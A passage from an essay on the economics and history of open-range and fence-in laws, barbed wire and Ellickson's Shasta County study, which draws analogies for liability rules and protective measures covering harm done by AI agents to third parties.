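The same doubt applies to figures from the South. J. Crawford King, whose research Centner cites, found that in 1879 Alabama counties with a fence-in rule had 62 acres of cotton per square mile (about 10 per cent of the land), while fence-out counties had 28 (about 4 per cent). But King also found that the fence-in counties of Alabama and Mississippi were the most important cotton areas in those states, so planters there had the most crop to protect and the most reason to want the law. Figures for a single year cannot show how far the law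 increased cotton planting and how far existing cotton planting led counties to adopt the law.

More cotton would not prove that the law was efficient, either. Legal History Blog's *Sawers on Race and the Closed Range after Emancipation* (2012) reprints an abstract by the legal scholar Brian Sawers, who reports that the first southern counties to close the range had the largest Black populations. On the open range, freed people could graze animals, hunt and forage. Sawers argues that once it closed, they had no alternative to sharecropping, or farming a landowner's fields for a share of the crop. His preliminary results suggest that the motive was control of labour. If he is right, some of the extra cotton may have been grown by people who could no longer support themselves from the open range.

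### How Kansas counties chose

Kansas in 1875 is a good place to study how counties chose between open-range and fence-in laws. The counties had split about evenly, the state had just taken a detailed agricultural census, and barbed wire had barely arrived. Sanchez and Nugent used the census to test explanations historians and economists had offered for the split.

They found that interest groups did matter, but that the usual division between farmers and cattlemen was too simple. Corn farmers' interests aligned with those of cattle producers, and the main division was between these two groups and wheat farmers. This makes sense if many corn growers fed their crop to their own cattle. Those growers lost corn to other people's animals but also gained from free grazing, while wheat farmers without herds had only the losses.

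Sanchez and Nugent also question the accepted view that population density determined the rule. In the worked example with 5, 16 and 40 farms, which rule was cheaper depended only on the number of farms. Kansas counties' choices do not seem to have followed that number so closely. This doesn't refute the example, because a county could adopt the more expensive rule if the people who gained from it had more influence.

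Nearly all the Kansas counties that adopted the herd law had less woodland than the counties that did not (Hornbeck 2010, *Barbed Wire*). Anyone who compares the two groups to measure the law's effect is therefore also comparing open prairie with timbered land and, to some extent, wheat country with corn country.

### Neighbouring counties under different rules

Comparing neighboring counties can reduce this problem, since they are likely to have similar soil, weather and access to markets. Huang's *Fence Laws* compares adjacent counties that had different fence laws in eight Great Plains states, using every county-level change in those laws from each state's earliest legislative session to 1930.

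Moving liability from farmers to livestock owners increased the acreage in farms, the total value of output and investment in machinery. The gains came from farming more land. Huang found no detectable effect on average productivity or the concentration of landholding. The effects on land use, output and settlement persisted, which suggests that neighbours did not simply bargain around the law.

The rule also affected how people acquired land. Where the law put more liability on farmers, a smaller share of land went to people who paid cash for it. Huang found no effect on homesteading, under which settlers could obtain public land by living on and farming it. Perhaps cash buyers, who could shop around, considered the cost of a fence when deciding where to buy.

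Huang had reached similar results in a dissertation summary, *The Impact of Innovation, Regulation, and Market Power on Economic Development* (2023), using a different method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group of counties with the change in another. That analysis also linked fence-in rules to more farmland, more land under grain, and a higher total value of farm output. But the summary reports higher productivity, while the later comparison of adjacent counties, which Huang presented at Northwestern's *Seminar in Economic History* (2024), detects no change in average productivity. The increase in farmland is the safer finding because it appears with both methods.

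The 2023 summary also reports that land values did not rise along with output. This is puzzling because buyers should have been willing to pay more for farms if the new law had made them more profitable. Settlers may have brought poorer land into use, which would pull down the average price. Or the gains to farmers may have been small once they had paid for the extra labour and machinery.

Comparing neighbouring counties also has weaknesses. Adjacent counties with the same soil may still have had different politics, and whatever led one to adopt the law could also have led its people to plant more. The comparison can also overstate how much farming the law added overall, because some settlers may simply have chosen one county over the other. If a settler who would have farmed in the fence-out county chooses the fence-in county next door, one county gains a farm and the other loses one, so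 the gap between them grows by two farms while the region's total stays the same.

### What barbed wire changed

Hornbeck studied a change in the cost of fencing rather than in the law. In 1872 the country's fences were worth about as much as all its livestock, and annual repairs cost more than all levels of government collected in taxes. On the Plains, where timber was scarce, a farmer might buy five or ten acres of woodland and drive up to fifteen miles in winter to split rails.

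Joseph Glidden, an Illinois farmer, patented the most successful design for barbed wire in 1874. The price of a hundred pounds of wire then fell quickly:

| Year | Price per 100 pounds |
|---|---|
| 1874 | $20.00 |
| 1880 | $10.00 |
| 1885 | $4.20 |
| 1890 | $3.45 |
| 1897 | $1.80 |

In Iowa, a rod (16½ feet) of wooden fence cost between $0.91 and $1.31 to build in 1871. A rod of barbed-wire fence cost $0.60 in 1874 and less than $0.30 by 1885, and took less than half as long to put up as wooden fence. Farmers and ranchers in the Dakotas, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas had about 12 million rods of wire fence in 1880 and 413 million rods, or roughly 1.3 million miles, in 1900.

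Wire became cheap mainly because steelmakers had adopted the Bessemer process, which had nothing to do with farming on the Plains. Hornbeck therefore has an advantage over researchers who study fence laws, which counties chose for themselves.

Everyone could buy the wire, so he looked for counties where it would make more difference, which he reasoned were those where farmers had no timber. He estimated that a county needed to be about 4 per cent woodland for every farm to have its own woodlot. He therefore compared counties with no woodland to counties with 6 per cent, where farmers already had enough timber for fencing. As a check, he compared counties at 6 per cent to counties at 12 per cent, where the extra timber should not have mattered much. His sample covered 377 counties in six states.

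His main measure was the share of farmland that was "improved", which in the census meant land that people had ploughed, mowed, cleared or built on. Fencing grassland did not count. The table shows how many more percentage points this share grew in the less wooded county of each pair.

| Decade | No woodland compared with 6% | 6% woodland compared with 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
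| 1880–1890 | 10.0 | −0.4 |
| 1890–1900 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 1900–1910 | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| 1910–1920 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Counties without woodland gained about 19 points between 1880 and 1900, as wire was spreading. They gained almost nothing before then, and nothing after 1900, when nearly all new fences everywhere were wire. The result holds after adjusting for soil, railways and distance west. Hornbeck's estimate for new settlement is less robust. The share of county land in farms rose by 26 points in the baseline comparison, but by only about 15 after he adjusted for how far west a county lay.

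Between 1880 and 1890, crop output per acre harvested rose 23 per cent more in counties with no woodland than in counties with 6 per cent woodland. Roaming cattle do less harm to hay than to grain, and hay yields did not change, while yields of the more vulnerable crops rose by 29 per cent. Part of the overall gain may have been a recovery from a poor harvest, since wheat in the treeless part of Kansas did unusually badly in 1879. The contrast with hay makes it unlikely that weather explains the whole gain.

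Barbed wire also helps a farmer control his own cattle, which might have raised output even on an isolated farm. But cattle numbers did not rise substantially in the treeless counties during the 1880s, and counties specialised more in either crops or cattle. Hornbeck takes this as a sign that much of the benefit came from keeping other people's animals out.

He estimates that wire raised the value of farmland in the less wooded counties by $103 million, or about 0.9 per cent of US GDP in 1880. This was a one-time rise in land value, not a yearly addition to income. The estimate has a wide margin of error and assumes that counties with more than 6 per cent woodland gained nothing. Most of the useful variation in woodland came from the eastern Plains, so the results may not apply to the drier ranching country further west.

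### Why Huang and Hornbeck disagree about the law

Huang finds that the fence rule had lasting effects. Based on evidence from two states, Hornbeck writes that herd laws "appear to have been of little benefit" and that farmers got effective protection only when barbed wire arrived.

Nebraska made livestock owners liable throughout the state in 1871. If farmers could rely on the new law, it should have helped most in counties without timber for fences. But during the 1870s, the improved share of farmland in counties with no woodland fell by 22 percentage points relative to counties with 6 per cent woodland. It then rose by 29 points in the 1880s. This is evidence that the law did not do the job of a fence. However, the test would miss any benefit that farmers in wooded and treeless counties shared equally.

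Hornbeck compared Kansas counties that had adopted the herd law by 1880 with those that had not. The figures are again percentage-point differences in growth.

| Measure | Herd-law counties, 1870–1880 | Herd-law counties, 1880–1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of county land in farms | +26 | −7 |
| Share of farmland improved | −6 | +20 |
| Share of all county land improved | +3 | +11 |

The herd law looks very effective in the first row and useless in the second, partly because of how the improved share is calculated. A settler who claims raw prairie adds to the county's farmland at once but improves it only as he ploughs, so a law that attracted settlers could lower the improved share for some years. The estimate in the second row is also imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 8, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

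The 26-point rise in settled land matches Huang's finding of more farmland without better farming. Hornbeck suggests instead that places that were filling up quickly got the law adopted. Huang's comparison of neighbours makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but cannot rule it out. The two studies are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. In Kansas, the law may have drawn people to land they could not farm intensively until fencing became cheap.

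Hornbeck also reports that a statewide Kansas herd law of 1889 produced no relative gains in the counties that had not already adopted one. This is weak evidence, because Peters dates the statewide rule to 1929. If Peters is right, Hornbeck was looking for the effect of a law that did not yet cover the whole state.

Hornbeck attributes the poor results of the herd laws mainly to weak enforcement. A farmer who lost a field of corn had to prove the damage and make the cattle's owner pay, which was hard on the frontier. Many people were also used to the idea that crops, rather than cattle, should be fenced. Kansas farmers kept spending heavily on fences after the law changed, which makes sense if they doubted they could collect damages, since a wire fence protected the crop without a lawsuit.

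Enforcement may also help reconcile the two studies. Hornbeck's tests of the herd laws mostly concern the 1870s, while Huang's data run to 1930. By then, courts were probably easier to reach and claims for damages worth more. Cheap wire also made it easier for livestock owners to comply with a fence-in rule, so cheap wire and better enforcement may have reinforced each other.

Hornbeck also cannot fully separate the effects of wire from those of law. A wire fence could count as a lawful fence, which entitled the farmer to compensation. Fences could also need legal protection, since disputes over who could enclose land led to fence-cutting wars that lasted into the late 1880s.

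Even so, cheap wire seems to have made the law less urgent. Local newspapers that had campaigned for herd laws began saying that every farm needed some fencing. After 1884, the Kansas State Board of Agriculture, which had reported on each county's decision in the 1870s, stopped recording which counties had the law.

The evidence is stronger for wire than for the law. The price of wire fell for outside reasons, and the gains came at the right time and in the crops that cattle damage most. Huang gives good grounds for thinking the law mattered too, but a comparison of counties that chose their own rules cannot be quite as convincing.

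### Liability and cheaper protection for AI agents

The first implication for AI agents is that a liability rule and a cheaper protective technology are separate policies. Making developers or deployers pay for the harm their agents do to third parties changes who bears the loss, while making it cheaper to keep agents out of computer systems reduces the loss itself, whoever would have borne it. Barbed wire helped farmers who had no legal claim against the rancher next door. A cheap and effective defence would likewise help third parties when they cannot identify the agent's deployer or the deployer has no money.

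Governments can therefore support better defences without first settling who should be liable. They should also not expect a new liability rule to substitute for those defences. Under a herd law, a farmer had to find out whose cattle had eaten the corn and then collect damages from the owner. A third party harmed by an AI agent would need to trace the agent to a company, show what it did and get the company to pay. If those steps are too difficult, a strict liability rule may have as little effect as the herd law seems to have had on ploughing in the 1870s.

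Hornbeck's results also show that barbed wire mostly helped farmers who lacked timber for fences, while those who already had it gained little. Similarly, subsidies for protecting computer systems would probably achieve the most among organisations that cannot afford protection now.

If states adopt different liability rules for AI agents, researchers who compare them will face the same problem as those who study fence laws. A state with few AI companies may find it easier to pass a strict law, and may have fewer incidents regardless of the law. Companies could also move their operations across state lines, as settlers and herds could. Researchers would learn more if states began recording incidents and security spending before the rules changed, because they could then compare each state with its own past.

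They would also need to decide what counts as success. None of the fence studies measured total welfare, the gains to everyone minus the losses. Vogel and King looked at crops, and Sanchez and Nugent looked at why counties chose a rule. Huang measured land use, farm output and investment. Hornbeck came closest by putting a value on the benefit to farmers, but his figure leaves out what ranchers lost when fences closed off free grazing.

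More farmland is not necessarily better, as Coase's example of the $12 crop showed. Similarly, if a liability rule led companies to deploy fewer AI agents, that alone would not show whether the rule had worked. Researchers would have to compare the harm avoided with the value of the work the agents would have done.

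## What interviews in Shasta County show about rules in practice

Census figures show how much land people farmed under each fence rule, but not what farmers did when a neighbour's cow got into their corn. Ellickson went to Shasta County, at the northern end of California's Central Valley, to find out. He published the results in his 1986 article and expanded them into the book *Order without Law* (1991).

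Ellickson wanted a place that had often changed its rule on straying cattle, and looked at half a dozen in California before choosing Shasta. Its elected Board of Supervisors had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945, each time making the change in liability that Coase had imagined. In 1973 the board closed 56 square miles around Round Mountain. In 1982 it refused to close an adjoining 96 square miles around Oak Run. This let Ellickson compare people living under the two rules and ask how life had changed after a closure.

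He concentrated on the southern edge of the Round Mountain closure, a straight line eight miles long. The people who drew the line did not live near it, and it crossed very varied country. Landowners on either side therefore probably differed little except in the law that applied to them, which is rarely true of landowners in different counties.

Shasta County differed somewhat from the setting of Coase's parable, in that harvested crops covered only 1 per cent of the land and most of that was hay. Many of the ranchers' neighbours were "ranchette" owners, often retirees or people from the cities, who lived on 5 to 40 acres and kept a few animals at most. Some ranchers, whom Ellickson calls modernists, kept their cattle behind fences all year. Others, the traditionalists, let theirs roam unfenced mountain forest in summer, and those herds provoked most of the campaigns to close the range.

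### How he did the study

Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982. He spoke with 28 landowners, of whom 11 were cattle ranchers, 4 were farmers and 13 owned ranchettes. The other interviews were with people who might deal with stray livestock through their work, such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He also searched court files for lawsuits over stray animals, and hired a specialist to examine aerial photographs from October 1973, two months before the Round Mountain closure, and from August 1980. The specialist found nothing in the photographs that cast doubt on the interviews.

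He admits several weaknesses. His sample of twenty-eight landowners was small and not random. He looked for people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or campaigned over the range, so they were probably older, wealthier and more active in local affairs than most of their neighbours. He used no standard questionnaire. Some people's memories were faulty, and he suspected a few of retelling events in their own favour. The photographs are only a rough check, since they were taken from too far away to show fences or single animals.

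### What people knew about the law

Ellickson asked 25 landowners which rule covered their land, and 21 knew. He thinks this share was unusually high because the fight over Oak Run had ended only months earlier. Eleven people told him whether they had known the rule when they bought their land, and only three said they had. The sample is tiny, but it is evidence against the idea that buyers look for land with a favourable fence law.

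Nobody interviewed in Shasta County had a full working knowledge of the law. Residents thought cattlemen had all the rights on open range and their neighbours had all the rights on closed range. Even the two most sophisticated open-range ranchers among them did not know that a lawful fence strengthened a farmer's claim. The best-informed people were the county's animal control officer and the state's brand inspector, neither of whom had legal training.

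Lawyers and judges understood the law less well than ranchers in one respect. They tended to assume that a cattle owner on closed range was liable only if negligent, when the rule was strict liability. One insurance adjuster thought the whole county was closed range. Another believed that "closed range" just meant places with fences. Two other adjusters knew more but implied that they would not check which rule applied before settling a claim.

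### How neighbours dealt with stray cattle

Most cattlemen believed that an owner should be responsible for his animals on both open and closed range. One compared free grazing on a neighbour's grass to sitting down uninvited to a dinner someone else's wife cooked. When Kevin O'Hara's (a pseudonym) cattle destroyed a corn crop worth less than $100, he had to work hard to get his neighbour to accept payment. The law required him to pay because he lived on closed range, but he told Ellickson that he would have felt just as responsible on open range.

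Every landowner in the study had found someone else's livestock on their land. A good neighbour phoned the owner, who came promptly, apologised and took the animals home. Victims absorbed small losses. A rancher might feed a stray for months until the next round-up, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never billed the owner. His own cattle strayed too, so he expected the costs to balance in the long run.

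When favours and losses between neighbours didn't balance, they kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. The account covered everything they did together, including water supply, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a farmer might forgive some lost grass because he owed the rancher for help with water. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a rancher named Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn, but Brennan refused, partly because he thought he should not have left the bales unfenced and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

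Owners who ignored complaints faced retaliation. It began with gossip, which usually worked on families who had lived there for generations. Some victims drove the strays to a place where the owner would have trouble collecting them. Fear of violence also helped keep order. Six landowners readily said they had threatened to kill trespassing animals, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle, although this was a crime. One rancher said he had castrated a bull that kept trespassing, after a law enforcement official promised to ignore it.

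Ranchette owners were more likely than ranchers to call a county official, but almost nobody sued. In most years, the county's courts received no private lawsuits over trespassing livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember any rancher filing a claim for trespass damage in 20 years.

### Frank Ellis and the limits of gossip

Ellis, a rancher and real estate broker, moved to Oak Run in about 1973 and bought a 2,500-acre ranch. By 1981 his cowboys were running two to three thousand cattle at large in an area where nearly all the other ranchers used fences. Deliberately herding cattle onto someone else's land was a trespass under both open-range and fence-in law, but Ellis thought open-range law allowed him to herd them onto any unfenced land. Nobody Ellickson interviewed realised that Ellis might have gone beyond his rights.

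At least eight ranchette owners built fences specifically to keep Ellis's animals out. Local gossip had no effect on him. His neighbours then complained to the directors of the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what other big ranchers thought, but he was indifferent to them too. Ellis had been in the county for about nine years, and the association's president said that informal pressure would not work on a man who hadn't been there "all that long".

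Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, kept a few animals behind a five-strand fence on his 20-acre ranchette. Ellis's cattle jumped the fence or broke through it several times. When Heinz telephoned, Ellis sent men who chased the cattle around the field until the animals were tired enough to coax out, which damaged the fence further. Heinz eventually seized three of Ellis's animals, kept them for three months without telling him, and sued him for $750. Ellis countersued for $1,500 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, alleging that Heinz had shot two of his cows, which Heinz denied. They settled in December 1981, and Ellis's insurer paid Heinz $400, including $100 for his lawyer.

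Heinz also petitioned the county to close the range around Oak Run. He collected only 42 signatures, while a rival petition had 146. But the local supervisor, John Caton, said he would support the closure unless Ellis fenced three miles of a road where drivers kept hitting cattle. The fence Ellis built, which may have cost him as much as $10,000, made the road safer but did not help Heinz.

Ellis's creditors eventually forced him out. He had bought hundreds of cattle on credit, and when beef prices fell, his banks took the animals. When he left the county in May 1982, he ordered his men to destroy the new fence. His neighbours' sanctions had not worked because they depended on his wanting their good opinion, which he did not need.

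### Why the rule made so little difference

Ellickson concludes that Coase's parable gives the right result for the wrong reason. Closing the range did not change the quality of the fences between properties or the way people settled trespass disputes. In the parable, neighbours bargain around the law, but transaction costs in Shasta County were too high for that. Learning and enforcing the law was more trouble than a little lost grass was worth, so people ignored it and relied on norms that they could easily enforce themselves.

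Huang, by contrast, found that fence laws on the Great Plains had lasting effects on farming before 1930. The price of fencing may explain much of the difference. Ellickson estimates that before barbed wire, a mile of fence cost about as much as an average family earned in a year. In 1981, a year's income would have bought at least five miles. Shasta ranchers also wanted fences to keep their cattle away from rustlers, poisonous plants and other people's bulls. Fenced land rented for about $10 a month for a cow and calf, compared with about $3 for unfenced land. Most ranchers would have fenced under either rule, so changing the rule could have little effect on fencing.

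The law did matter in some parts of the county. Ellickson reports that closing an area reduced the number of loose cattle there, because traditionalists feared having to pay for road accidents. Near Round Mountain, mountain cattle entered John Woodbury's alfalfa field almost weekly in 1973. By the early 1980s, after many of the ranchers who leased the forest had declined to renew, this happened only a couple of times a year. Ellickson does not say why they left. If the closure was one reason, the law helped protect Woodbury's crop by making ranchers fear liability to drivers.

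Road accidents also help explain why people fought politically over a rule that they ignored in daily life, a puzzle raised in *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of the book. Residents believed that closing the range would make cattle owners pay for far more collisions. Ellickson thinks they exaggerated the effect, but the belief gave both sides a reason to fight over the rule.

### What critics said

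Ellickson argues that norms like these develop in close-knit groups, where power is widely shared and information about people's conduct circulates easily. The anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors* (1993), replies that Shasta County was not such a group. Ranchers had deeper roots, better ties to officials and more political allies than ranchette owners. She argues that ranchers were also defending their own position when they dismissed people like Ellis and Heinz as "bad apples" or "odd ducks", and that Ellickson accepted their judgement too easily. *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* makes the broader complaint that scholars of informal rules tend to treat a group as uniform and overlook its members' different incentives.

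Yngvesson also doubts that the rarity of lawsuits proves much about neighbourliness. Court staff often regard quarrels between neighbours as a nuisance, and a ranchette owner with little money might absorb a loss because suing would cost too much. This is a good objection to Ellickson's account of the norms, but it supports his point about transaction costs, since a victim gains little from a right they cannot afford to enforce. The objection also makes the informal system look less fair, because some of the people whose restraint ranchers praised may have felt they had no choice.

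Her other main argument is that law and norms were never separate. Officials discouraged complaints by explaining the cattlemen's open-range rights, and pressured ranchers by threatening to change those rights. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, similarly objects that Ellickson treats law as little more than the trespass rules that lawyers know, although ownership and the county itself are also legal arrangements.

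Ellickson's book partly answers these criticisms. By Yngvesson's account, he accepts that close-knit groups need some basic rights, legal or otherwise, before their members can deal with one another. He also describes "feedback loops" through which law can influence norms. Yngvesson finds these additions clumsy, and they do not address her point about unequal power. But neither critic shows that closing the range changed how neighbours settled crop damage, so their criticisms do not refute Ellickson's narrower finding.

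Ellickson's larger theory, that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' total welfare, is more vulnerable. The review essay *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993) warns of circular reasoning. If one neighbour keeps giving more than he receives, a defender of the theory can always say that the favours will even out later, perhaps in the next generation. The essay also questions Ellickson's claim that neighbours avoid paying each other for fence repairs because the labour is hard to value. Ranchers who hire workers know the going rate, and may simply think that neighbours don't pay each other. The interviews are good evidence that Shasta's norms worked tolerably for most ranchers, but much weaker evidence that no other arrangement would have worked better.

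### Whether such norms could govern AI agents

Brands usually showed who owned a stray, and most losses were small. Shasta neighbours also expected to deal with one another for years, and each risked harm from the other's animals. People without these ties were more willing to go to court. Two traditionalist brothers repeatedly took motorists to small claims court for killing their cattle. Ellickson considered one of them a deviant by local standards, but added that the suits were not entirely out of place against truckers, who were "strangers from another subculture" (quoted by Yngvesson).

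An AI company and a third party harmed by its agent will often be more like the rancher and the trucker than like two ranchers. Suppose an agent corrupts the customer records of a small online shop. The shop may never deal with the developer or deployer again, so it has no favours to withhold. It probably has no agents that could cause the company similar trouble in return. It may not even know whose agent did the damage.

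Strangers also can't count on small losses evening out, as neighbors can. A rancher who absorbed the loss of $50 of feed could expect the same treatment when his own cow got out. If a company's AI agent costs each of 10,000 strangers $50, the losses all run in one direction. Each stranger may sensibly decide not to pursue $50, and the company then pays nothing for $500,000 of harm.

The conditions are more likely to hold within the technology industry. Developers, cloud providers and software platforms deal with one another constantly, and can punish each other by cutting off access or refusing to cooperate. A nonprofit group, rather than Hugging Face, filed the September 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. This is consistent with firms in the same industry avoiding suing each other, as ranchers did, although Hugging Face may have had other reasons. Such firms could develop their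 own version of the rancher's telephone call, with a prompt warning and help in cleaning up.

But many of these firms also have contracts, so their informal settlements might not resemble those in Shasta County. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, distinguishes people who settle privately because they know what a court would do from people who replace the courts with their own sanctions. A developer and a deployer who settle a dispute under their contract belong to the first group, because they still rely on the law. Richman adds that perhaps the most useful feature of public courts is that they are open to strangers. Third parties with no ties to an AI company have the greatest need for that access.

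Public opinion might partly restrain AI companies. Ela argues in *Law and Norms in Collective Action* that social norms can influence behaviour even in large, loose-knit groups, using carbon emissions as the example. A company that needs customers and skilled staff has more reason to care about its reputation than Ellis had. But a dramatic break-in is much more likely to attract attention than thousands of $50 losses, and a company that doesn't need public approval could cause a lot of harm before anything else stopped it.

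Companies that build or deploy AI agents at scale would also have more reason than ranchers to learn the law, because a company whose agents cause thousands of incidents can spread the cost of legal advice over all of them, while a rancher had only a few strays a year. A liability rule could therefore change a company's behaviour if enough victims made claims, but many victims, like the Shasta landowners, would have losses too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Insurers could also weaken the rule's effect if they settled routine claims without checking the law, as adjusters in Shasta County did.

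## How the rule was changed and who lost by it

Few ranchers in Shasta County lost much when the supervisors closed their range, because most already kept their cattle behind fences. In Georgia a century earlier, the same change took away the land where many poor families fed their animals. Georgia had been open range since 1755, so even landless families could keep cows and hogs.

*Race and Property After the Civil War* (Sawers 2018) traces how the law changed in Georgia. In 1870 a coalition of Black and upcountry interests defeated a bill to let counties close the range. White Democrats then regained control of the state government, and in 1872 the legislature passed a law that let each county vote to replace fence-out with fence-in. Georgians called the new rule the "stock law" or, confusingly, the "no fence law", because crops no longer needed a fence. Planters had wanted only landowners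 to vote, but the act let all voters take part.

Only a dozen counties closed the range in the next ten years, so in 1881 legislators let each militia district, a subdivision of a county, hold its own vote.

The size of the voting unit could change the result. Suppose a county has three districts of 100 voters each, and the stock law gets 60 votes in the first, 40 in the second and 30 in the third. In a countywide vote, the law fails by 170 to 130. If the districts vote separately, the first adopts it, and the 40 opponents there lose their grazing because votes against the law in the other two districts no longer count toward the result in theirs.

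By 1890 the legislature had also closed the range by its own act in 14 whole counties and parts of 16 others. Most of these were in the Black Belt, the band of plantation counties where Black Georgians were most numerous. By 1889, 44 of the 64 Black Belt counties had a closed range in whole or in part. In more than half of those, the legislature had closed it after voters chose to keep it open.

### What Georgia's officials reported in 1889

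The Georgia Department of Agriculture's *Crop Report for the Month of August, 1889* includes a survey of how the law was working. The department wrote to the ordinaries, who were the county probate judges, and to its crop correspondents, who sent it regular reports on local farming. It counted 37 counties that had adopted the stock law whole, 36 that had adopted it in some districts, 3 that had rejected it and 61 that had held no vote. The regional lists, which differ from those totals by one county in each column, show where the law had spread:

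| Region | Whole county | Some districts | No vote held |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Middle | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Southwest | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| East | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Southeast | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Thomas Jones, an earlier commissioner of agriculture, had recommended something close to this pattern in 1875. He had tried to find out what Georgians spent each year on fencing crops and fencing stock, but the answers varied too much to compare. He concluded that no single rule would suit the state. In the northern mountains and the wiregrass country of the south, fields were small and the range was large, so fencing in the stock was impractical. The planting regions had more cropland than pasture, so fencing the crops was a hardship there. Jones wanted the landowners of each county to decide, which would have excluded the tenants and labourers who could vote under the 1872 act.

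The counties that the department listed as having "adopted" the law include some that the legislature closed. The department marked only two this way, Bibb and Taliaferro, and noted that Taliaferro's voters had first rejected the law. But Sawers cites acts of 1881 in which the legislature also closed Monroe and Putnam, which are on the list without a mark. A "no" vote was not always final either. The department listed Chatham County as rejecting the law, but Chatham had voted for it by 1896, according to Justice Lumpkin's opinion in *Newton v. Ferrill*.

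Most of the replies were enthusiastic. One correspondent called the stock law "the grandest law that was ever given the agricultural world". Another, in Butts County, wrote that cows and hogs were becoming as much pets as the house cat. A reply from Hall County was less favorable: "Not satisfactory to renters, but a saving to landlords." Jasper County's ordinary described the law as "popular with land holders", and Clayton County's mentioned some discontent where landlords were ungenerous with pasture for their tenants. A DeKalb County correspondent wrote that the law had exterminated the sheep and that farmers were less prosperous than before.

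The commissioner of 1889 concluded that the law had given general satisfaction "almost without exception". His survey was likely to produce that answer because he asked about crop acreage, the quality of livestock, butter, beef and pork, and the prosperity of farmers, but not how many families had given up a cow. When poor families sell their thin animals, the average quality of those left rises, and several correspondents did report fewer but better cattle and hogs.

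The correspondents also seem to have liked the law more than their neighbours did. At least five of them, in north Georgia counties that had never voted on it, wrote that they wanted it, but the ordinary of Habersham County, in the same region, found people "almost unanimously opposed". Some of the improvements they reported may also have had other causes, since 1889 was a good year for farming. A Greene County correspondent listed several improvements but added that it would be strange if things had not got better anyway "in this age of progress". Because the correspondents favoured the law, their complaints that it hurt renters are more convincing.

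Opponents argued against the stock law in the newspapers. In 1887 a letter-writer in Dawson, Georgia, complained that it would "take rights away from the poor man" for the benefit of the rich (quoted by Sawers).

### Why voters refused a profitable change

Kantor (1990), in *Razorbacks, Ticky Cows, and the Closing of the Georgia Open Range*, estimated that closing the range would have brought net gains in parts of Georgia. If so, the winners there could have paid the losers to agree and still come out ahead. But holding out and leaving others to pay, the two obstacles Calabresi and Melamed described for the town park, stood in the way of a deal, and promises of compensation were expensive to enforce. Without a deal, county majorities generally voted against the law.

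According to Kantor, the legislature broke the deadlock by changing the voting rules in a way that guaranteed compensation to some of the expected losers. Some of that compensation was probably pasture. The complaint from Clayton County implies that tenants expected their landlords to provide it. Voters in a small district could hold a landlord to such a promise more easily than voters across a whole county.

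Other losers got nothing. When legislators closed the range in a county after its voters had refused, they did not need the losers' consent, so nobody had to offer the losers anything in return. South Carolina even limited what landlords could offer, with an 1877 law that barred a landlord in a closed county or district from letting a sharecropper keep more than two head of livestock.

### Hahn against Kantor and Kousser

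The best-known account of the losing side is the historian Steven Hahn's *The Roots of Southern Populism* (1983), which concentrates on Carroll and Jackson counties in the Georgia upcountry. Beatty's (1984) review, *Steven Hahn, The Roots of Southern Populism*, summarizes his argument. Before the Civil War, most white families there grew their own food. Afterwards they could get credit only on cotton, so they planted it and fell into debt to merchants. Smallholders and tenants who wanted to stay self-sufficient needed free grazing and regarded it as a natural right.

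Hahn also linked the fence votes of the 1880s to support in the 1890s for the Populists, a farmers' party. Places that had voted to keep the range open later tended to vote Populist, and *Supplanting the Roots of Southern Populism* (Kantor 1995) describes this correlation as central to Hahn's explanation. Hahn thought both votes expressed a culture of independent small producers who were resisting the market.

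Kousser (1984), reviewing *The Roots of Southern Populism*, objected that Hahn had based a sweeping reinterpretation of southern politics mainly on two counties. Kantor's dissertation, *Property Rights and Dynamics of Institutional Change* (1991), argued that the conflict was not simply between two classes, because people took sides according to what each expected to pay or save. It also found that roll-call votes on the enabling laws contradicted the idea that legislators wanted the closed range for social control. Kantor and Kousser (1993), in *Common Sense or Commonwealth?*, argued that the fight was over material interests rather than culture and that Hahn's conclusions failed statistical tests.

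Hahn protested that they had misrepresented him. Kantor and Kousser, in *A Rejoinder* (1993), put this down to his inability to understand statistics.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests, because Kantor's theory requires that some people expected to lose from a closed range, and Hahn describes some of those people. Hahn's further claim about culture is harder to prove, since farmers defending an old custom would vote the same way as farmers defending their hogs. Kantor and Kousser have the stronger argument on that point. But a net gain does not make the change fair. Kantor's estimate counts a dollar a planter saved on fence rails the same as a dollar of grazing a tenant lost, and the tenant probably needed it more.

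Whether the range was closed to control Black labour is still an open question. Sawers argues that it was, and that race explains the change in Georgia and five other southern states. Kantor's analysis of roll-call votes covers the laws that let local areas vote on closing the range, so it does not explain why legislators later overruled the voters.

Sawers's best evidence is the timing of the changes in Alabama and Mississippi. All-white legislatures there began closing the range in 1866. In the early 1870s, when Black legislators also served, both states reopened the range in several counties. Both closed more of the range after white Democrats returned to power. Changes in farming or in the price of fences can't easily explain those reversals.

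The evidence from Georgia is less clear, because the state had no similar reversal. A Douglas County correspondent told the 1889 survey that the "no fence" law "should have commenced with emancipation". He may have meant that the law would have kept freed people working in the fields, or that planters needed it once they had lost the enslaved workers who built their fences. Sawers also quotes A. J. Mitchell, a formerly enslaved man whose memories a federal project recorded decades later in Arkansas. Mitchell called the no-fence law "one of the lowest things they ever did".

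Kansas introduced its general county option in the same year as Georgia, but let commissioners rather than voters decide. The herd law helped poor settlers on the Kansas frontier, who had land, at the stockmen's expense. Much the same law hurt many poor families in Georgia because they had animals but no land.

### Who would lose under a rule for AI agents

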